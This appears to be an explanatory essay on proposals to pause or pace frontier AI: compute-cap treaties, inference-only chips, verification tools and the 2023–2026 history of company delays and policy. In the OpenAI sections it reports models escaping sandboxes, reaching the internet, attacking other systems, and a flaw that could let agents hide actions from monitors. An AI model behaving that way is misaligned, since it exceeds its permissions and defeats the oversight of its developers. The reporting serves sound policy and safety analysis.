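The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will make future models more capable with the same compute.

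To enforce these limits, governments in the coalition would first have to find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory onward. They would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the cap on hardware would help enforce the limit on training. But they could pass 10^22 in about 18 days, so a small group could still secretly train a model that should have had approval.

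Scher and colleagues would introduce the treaty in stages, from current arrangements to full control. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to make sure owners used them only to run existing models or for approved training. Devices built into the chips could later do much of this monitoring and let owners use the chips more freely. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Members could use export controls and sanctions against a country that refused to comply, and could disrupt its AI project if necessary.

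The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, since these could produce a dangerous model within the compute limit. Enforcing this would be much more intrusive than counting chips. A new method may fit on a few pages, so inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, exposing sensitive information and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

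### A pause built into the hardware

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models, for example to answer a question.

Training a model requires operations that running it, called inference, does not. To answer a question, a chip passes data through the model's weights once for each piece of text it produces, and the weights do not change. In training, chips must also work out how each weight contributed to an error, adjust the weights, and share the changes with thousands of other chips. An inference-only chip would make these steps impossible or extremely slow. One version would have a particular model's weights built into its circuits, so nobody could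 alter them.

Such model-specific chips already exist, according to a Mint article by three of the people behind the proposal, but few customers want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. If nobody were training new frontier models, the chips would stay useful for longer. Owners would gradually replace their training-capable chips, and governments could keep some of the old chips in internationally supervised centres for open scientific research. People would keep the benefits of existing AI, which should make the pause easier to accept than a ban on AI. However, the companies that owned the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

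*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that engineers could probably adapt some ordinary inference chips for training without much effort, as one has already done with an Amazon chip. Designers would therefore have to make new chips that are deliberately bad at training, and a rival with enough money would try to get around the restriction. The paper rates the idea as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to four years.

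Developers can also get new capabilities from a fixed model by giving it more time on each problem, choosing the best of many attempts, or connecting it to other software. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes these as ways to reach frontier performance without any further training compute. A hardwired pause would therefore slow progress but not stop it. It would also do little about models that were already dangerous when the pause began. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people ran it, even on small groups of chips, which might be prohibitively difficult.

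The hardwired pause would need both China and the United States to take part. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a while, but that the ten-year plan assumes both countries want a pause and can check on each other. The proposal therefore does not solve the problem of persuading them to want one. Holliday thought political will might be the hardest part.

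### Which verification tools exist

Governments can already find large groups of chips in several ways. A big data centre can use as much electricity as a city and is visible from space. Businesses also record expensive chips in their accounts because they can deduct the cost from their taxes. It is much harder to prove what the chips are doing, or that no others are hidden.

| Tool | What it would show | State in late 2026 |
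|---|---|---|
| Sales and tax records, power use, satellite images | Where large data centres are | Available |
| Auditors inside AI companies | What known developers are training | Available if companies and governments let them in |
| Location checks and stricter customer checks | Whether chips have gone to the wrong country or buyer | Partly available, and feasible more widely in about a year |
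| Monitoring of what chips are doing | Whether declared chips are training a new model | In development, and at first dependent on physical access |
| Tamper-resistant limits inside chips | Whether a chip has exceeded its permitted use | Mostly designs |
| Chips that resist conversion to training | That new production cannot feed a new race | Mostly designs |

The estimate of about a year comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The paper covers methods for enforcing American export controls, but notes that they could also help monitor a treaty. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. Nvidia has already developed optional location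 software for its customers.

Limits built into the chips are less advanced. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes caps on the number of operations and licences that expire unless renewed, but says that not all such mechanisms are ready to use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need not wait for new hardware, because they could give auditors full access to the major AI companies. Such audits could work for a slowdown among known developers, but they would provide much less assurance against a government with a secret data centre.

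Monitoring declared chips does not reveal research done on hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country might develop forbidden methods on a small hidden cluster, then use them for training on its large declared one. Inspectors could try to detect that use by reviewing the code for approved training runs. If the country also used the methods in secret, inspectors could do nothing unless intelligence agencies found the hidden site.

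Frontier training takes so much computing that complete deception is difficult today. Anyone cheating would have to run a huge data centre for months while pretending to use it for something else. Fithian compares this to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection instead of a single painting. Inspectors can miss some chips, as long as there are too few of them to change the balance between the two countries.

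Countries in a pause must also detect a violation in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a pause can hold only while each country could still respond to a secret advance by the other, and that growth in compute during the pause shortens the time available to do so. With twice as many chips, a country that broke the agreement could do a given amount of training in about half the time. A pause that allowed countries to keep adding training-capable chips would become less stable each year, even if everyone complied. Replacing those chips with inference-only ones would help.

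Controlling AI chips might make the end of a pause safer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has warned that developers with a large stock of unused compute could advance very quickly once an agreement ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose compute keeps growing while it waits. In its example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk, because the developer holds a fairly safe model during the pause and then passes through the dangerous stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about 13 months, because the developer then spends the year holding a more dangerous model. These results assume that the risk from each advance rises only in proportion to speed. If it rose more steeply, even an early pause could increase the total risk.

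### How long a compute limit would last

The main technical objection to all these limits is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^21, after ten years. Sixteen H100s could do that in about three days, and nobody would need permission for it under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

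Much depends on the rate, and estimates vary widely. The table shows how some possible rates would affect a task that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the task takes 10^24 operations | Years until it takes 10^22 | Operations needed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 22.7 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 | 9.8 × 10^22 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
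| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 × 10^16 |

A pause on large training runs might slow progress in training methods, because researchers often need such runs to learn whether a new method works at scale. Fewer companies would also pay for the research. But AI models running on permitted chips could also look for better methods, and researchers could test many of those methods in small experiments. No country has tried a pause of this kind, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

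The same efficiency gains would make secret training runs harder to detect. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 after five years and fewer than two after ten. These figures exaggerate the danger, because anyone could already use today's models during a pause, so a cheat would want to train a better one. A model that would take a hundred times as much compute as today's with current methods would need about 41,000 chips after five years, but only about 170 after ten, which would be much easier to hide.

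Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could do this whenever a model matched an earlier one's test results with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can also improve an existing model, usually with less than 1% of the original training compute, so the rules would have to cover improved models as well as those trained from scratch. Eventually the limits might cover computers that universities and small businesses own in large numbers. A compute limit can provide control for several years, perhaps a decade if progress in training methods slows, but not permanently.

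### Is AI harder to restrict than nuclear technology?

Economists call something excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is much less excludable than nuclear technology because it has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better methods reduce the need for them. According to the essay, export controls only delay when competitors catch up.

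The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a similar case and adds that no single regulator controls the money and expertise behind AI. It recommends that governments control the most dangerous uses rather than try to stop the technology.

*AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that the supply chains for AI chips and nuclear material share important features. "Breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb after deciding to break its commitments. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more, and the essay proposes a similar goal for AI. It attributes the agreement's collapse largely to politics, not to the idea of keeping a safe interval.

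Advanced chips are easier to restrict than nuclear material in one respect. Many countries have uranium, and several, including Pakistan and North Korea, have learned to enrich it despite export controls. But only one company sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and China has not matched these machines after years of trying. A country cut off from new chips could still use its old ones, but it would struggle to expand its computing capacity.

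In other respects, chips are harder to restrict than nuclear material. Businesses around the world already own millions of them for legitimate work, while few civilians have any use for bomb-grade uranium. The number of chips needed for a given AI model also keeps falling, whereas physics fixes the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. And a thief who copies a model's weights can give them to everyone, which isn't possible with a stolen bomb.

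How much control chips give governments depends on what they want to restrict. Governments have little chance of keeping existing open models from people who want them. For the next several years, the United States, China and the main chip suppliers could probably prevent anyone else from training much larger models, and the two countries could limit each other if both agreed to inspections. AI Frontiers is right that this power is temporary, but a few years could be valuable if developers used them to learn how to make more capable systems safe.

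## Attempts to slow frontier AI, 2023 to December 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the main developers. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

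No company announced a pause and no government imposed one after the open letter of March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so it was already doing part of what the signatories wanted, though not because of the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and later presented the largest version as better than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a competing company, xAI, in July. The signatories had not explained how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, and a developer that stopped could not have checked whether the others had stopped too.

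OpenAI accepted the idea of a slower pace in principle. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the letter, the company raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year, but gave no figure for the limit. It also proposed an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. No government has adopted the ban.

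### Conditional promises

Companies also made voluntary commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would hold back a model it judged too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Other developers wrote similar policies.

Anthropic has loosened its policy more than once. It originally promised to define its fourth level of risk before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised that part of the policy in 2024 and that the current version set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

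In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that is only a month ahead would lose its lead if it paused for six weeks. But developers are also most tempted to neglect safety when the race is close, so this kind of promise stops applying when it would be most useful.

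The change is good evidence for the race argument, because Anthropic's founders created the company to make AI safer, and it still found the disadvantages of keeping a promise to stop alone too great. But it is evidence about promises more than behaviour, since the new policy left Anthropic free to hold back whenever it chose.

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, Scientific American reported. The company cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said all the leading laboratories would have to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main one in 1987. It let each side inspect the other's missile bases, and AI companies have no comparable arrangement.

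### OpenAI's two pauses

From July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported that AI models being tested had taken actions their developers had not planned or had prohibited. Some models reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, so far without significant consequences, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

OpenAI had the most serious of these incidents, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company was then still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but it continued training at a smaller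 scale. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products also continued.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and to extend automated monitoring of what its models do. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, that would leave about 17% less capacity for the work itself, and this small slowdown continues after the pause ends.

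On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The company said the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and that it fixed the flaws before resuming training.

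OpenAI's account suggests that even a short pause can make development safer, but the outside evidence is less reassuring. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

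KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Stopping a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it does not remove the danger of the model misbehaving inside the company.

### The September essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing AI development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would then seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

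Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security.

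President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That reading was easy to reach because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while proposing that the United States keep denying it chips through export controls.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

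Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he thought companies now needed to go more slowly, and he described what Anthropic was doing and what the law should require of all frontier developers.

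Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he promised to extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

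Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

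Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles he wants in US law, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
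- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would again be exempt.
- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period would have more effect as development got faster. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop a new model with help from the previous one, and can do nothing useful during the wait. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 120 days to 210. If AI had cut development time to ten days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from 10 days to 100. However fast development became, a company could complete at most about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. With Anthropic's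 14-day wait it could complete 26, so the current trial would restrain only extremely fast self-improvement.

A company could weaken the limit by continuing to use its previous model for research during the wait. It could also split one large advance into several smaller ones, none of which produced a "much more capable" model, or label work as safety research when that work would also make the next model more capable. The agency in charge would need people inside the company who understood the research, which is one reason to combine the wait with embedded evaluators.

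Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A threshold does not become outdated when someone finds a way to train the same model with less computing power. But an inspector can count chips before training begins, whereas nobody can fully measure a model's abilities until it exists. Diario TI notes that Amodei suggested no specific thresholds, and he left setting them to a qualified agency.

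### OpenAI's moving limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might not be able to control an AI system far beyond human understanding, even if it had the right values.

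They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Researchers can now often read the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. Brockman has said this may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals 1/*p*, where *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next piece of text. A model that gives the right continuation an average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures and calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

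Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because each divides text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has about 4.6, although both predict the passage equally well. Companies can correct for this, but they would also need to agree on the test passages and keep them out of the training data.

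Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Perplexity also cannot show how far a model exceeds people. Researchers at Redwood found in 2022 that even fairly small language models already predicted text better than humans.

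The larger gap in the proposal is enforcement. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal relies on agreement between developers, while Amodei wants a law. He welcomed OpenAI's published figures as a step towards a common measure, so the two plans could be combined, with regulators using that measure to decide when stricter safeguards apply.

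Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt: each player would cooperate if it were confident the others would too. If the companies' statements are sincere, reliable inspection could change their behaviour a great deal. Slowing a company that preferred to win the race whatever its rivals did would also require a penalty.

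### What competitors did meanwhile

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site. Hassabis's support for pacing therefore did not stop Google from launching products. But Google had presumably trained much of what it released that autumn before Amodei wrote his first essay, and the releases do not show whether it has since slowed its training.

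Meta delayed one model, as Zuckerberg said, but Meta and China's Moonshot both published the weights of other models that autumn. Neither xAI nor any leading Chinese developer appears to have announced a pause in training.

Anthropic also kept releasing models: Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. By the end of November it had paused the general release of further frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

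### Washington and Beijing

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

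The accord covers the largest American developers, and the auditors could help them learn whether their rivals take similar precautions. The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Amazon, which makes its own frontier chips and models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

Congress could go further. Lotz reported on 30 November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Trump could veto any new federal law, and he has repeatedly said he does not want to slow the industry.

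The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety. After Trump received Xi in Washington in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, for example, the United States could explain that it had not ordered the attack, though the channel would not have prevented the escape.

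When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they disagreed about regulating AI internationally but, according to Trump's Treasury Secretary, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments can accept such limits without giving up any capability they want, because commanders have good reasons to keep control of their weapons. Limiting AI training would require a much larger sacrifice, and neither government has publicly offered to do it.

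### Comparing the delays with the gaps

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The table compares several delays with those gaps, taking "a few months" as three.

| Delay | Share of a 3-month gap | Share of a 6-month gap | Share of a 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
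| OpenAI's second training pause, 11 days | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| OpenAI's first training pause, 14 days | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, about 4 months | 132% | 66% | 33% |

Amodei's description of the six weeks is fair for a race between American companies, because a six-week delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead. It would use up much less of the American lead over China, so American companies could all wait six weeks and still be ahead of China. For delays shorter than that lead, it may be enough for the few American companies at the frontier to wait, and a US law could bind them all. A delay of a year or more would require Chinese developers to wait too.

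The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it concerns a release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic could still use the model and learn from it while customers waited.

The six-week delay is less impressive when compared with the speed of development. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff that autumn, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in about 26 weeks as it used to make in a year. If it added a six-week halt to every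 such period, the same progress would take 32 weeks, which is still about 1.6 times as fast as a year before, and a single delay would slow it even less.

The delay is also only partial. Smaller research projects at Anthropic continue, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Chips that are not pretraining a new model can run experiments or serve customers. The company may therefore have better methods when the six-week delay ends in January.

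But some work has moved from making models more capable to making them safer. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Brockman says OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. All these figures come from the companies. If the employees stay in their new jobs, these transfers may slow capability research for longer than the pauses did.

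The attempts of 2026 therefore had some effect. At least two leading developers gave up several weeks of training without an international agreement or a law, although their rivals had not promised to do the same. Both companies chose delays short enough to keep their position, as a more careful version of the race argument predicts. A simple version would predict that neither would stop.

### Too little, self-serving or a gift to China

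Some critics think the companies are doing far too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposed laws but doubts they would restrain a company determined to evade them, since it could write risk reports that met the requirements but revealed little. He also thinks that, to protect their trade secrets, companies have not given the embedded evaluators the full access they promised. The evaluators' access is still an improvement, since outsiders previously had to rely almost entirely on what developers chose to publish.

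In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the danger much higher than the companies' short delays imply. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was speaking only for himself. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He argues that developers should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and oversight they would need to slow down more later.

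Christiano's estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases. His argument about timing does not depend on so high a figure. If a hard stop may become necessary within a few years, governments need inspectors and legal powers in place beforehand, and slower development would give them more time to create both.

Other critics think the proposals serve the companies. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training and that only Anthropic will decide when the model is safe enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, so the announcement was only partly new.

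The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement there would carry legal risk. The company therefore probably did postpone something. The rise in the share price is weak evidence about motives, because index funds had to buy the stock that day whatever Amodei wrote. Embedded evaluators could settle much of the dispute over dates if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish what they found.

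A related complaint is that regulation would protect the leading companies from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that regulating frontier laboratories would let firms with large legal departments write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's plan would exempt smaller companies, so the rules would apply to a new firm only as it approached the frontier. The objection about officials is harder to answer. A regulator that can block any training run needs limits on its own power, such as published standards and a right of appeal to the courts.

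The remaining objection is that a slowdown would help China. If the American lead is six to twelve months and every American developer stops for six weeks while Chinese developers continue, the lead would fall to about four and a half to ten and a half months. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, as ChinaTalk's estimates suggest. Amodei would also tighten controls on chips and on China's remote access to data centres to protect the lead.

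Delays of a few weeks therefore help China only slightly, if at all, but they would help it more if American companies repeated them and Chinese companies did not. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes and leaves room for much more caution. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, took part. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but his other reasons for continuing would. If Amodei would accept one, he and his stricter critics disagree mainly about whether governments could arrange and verify it; otherwise, they also disagree about how dangerous it is to continue.
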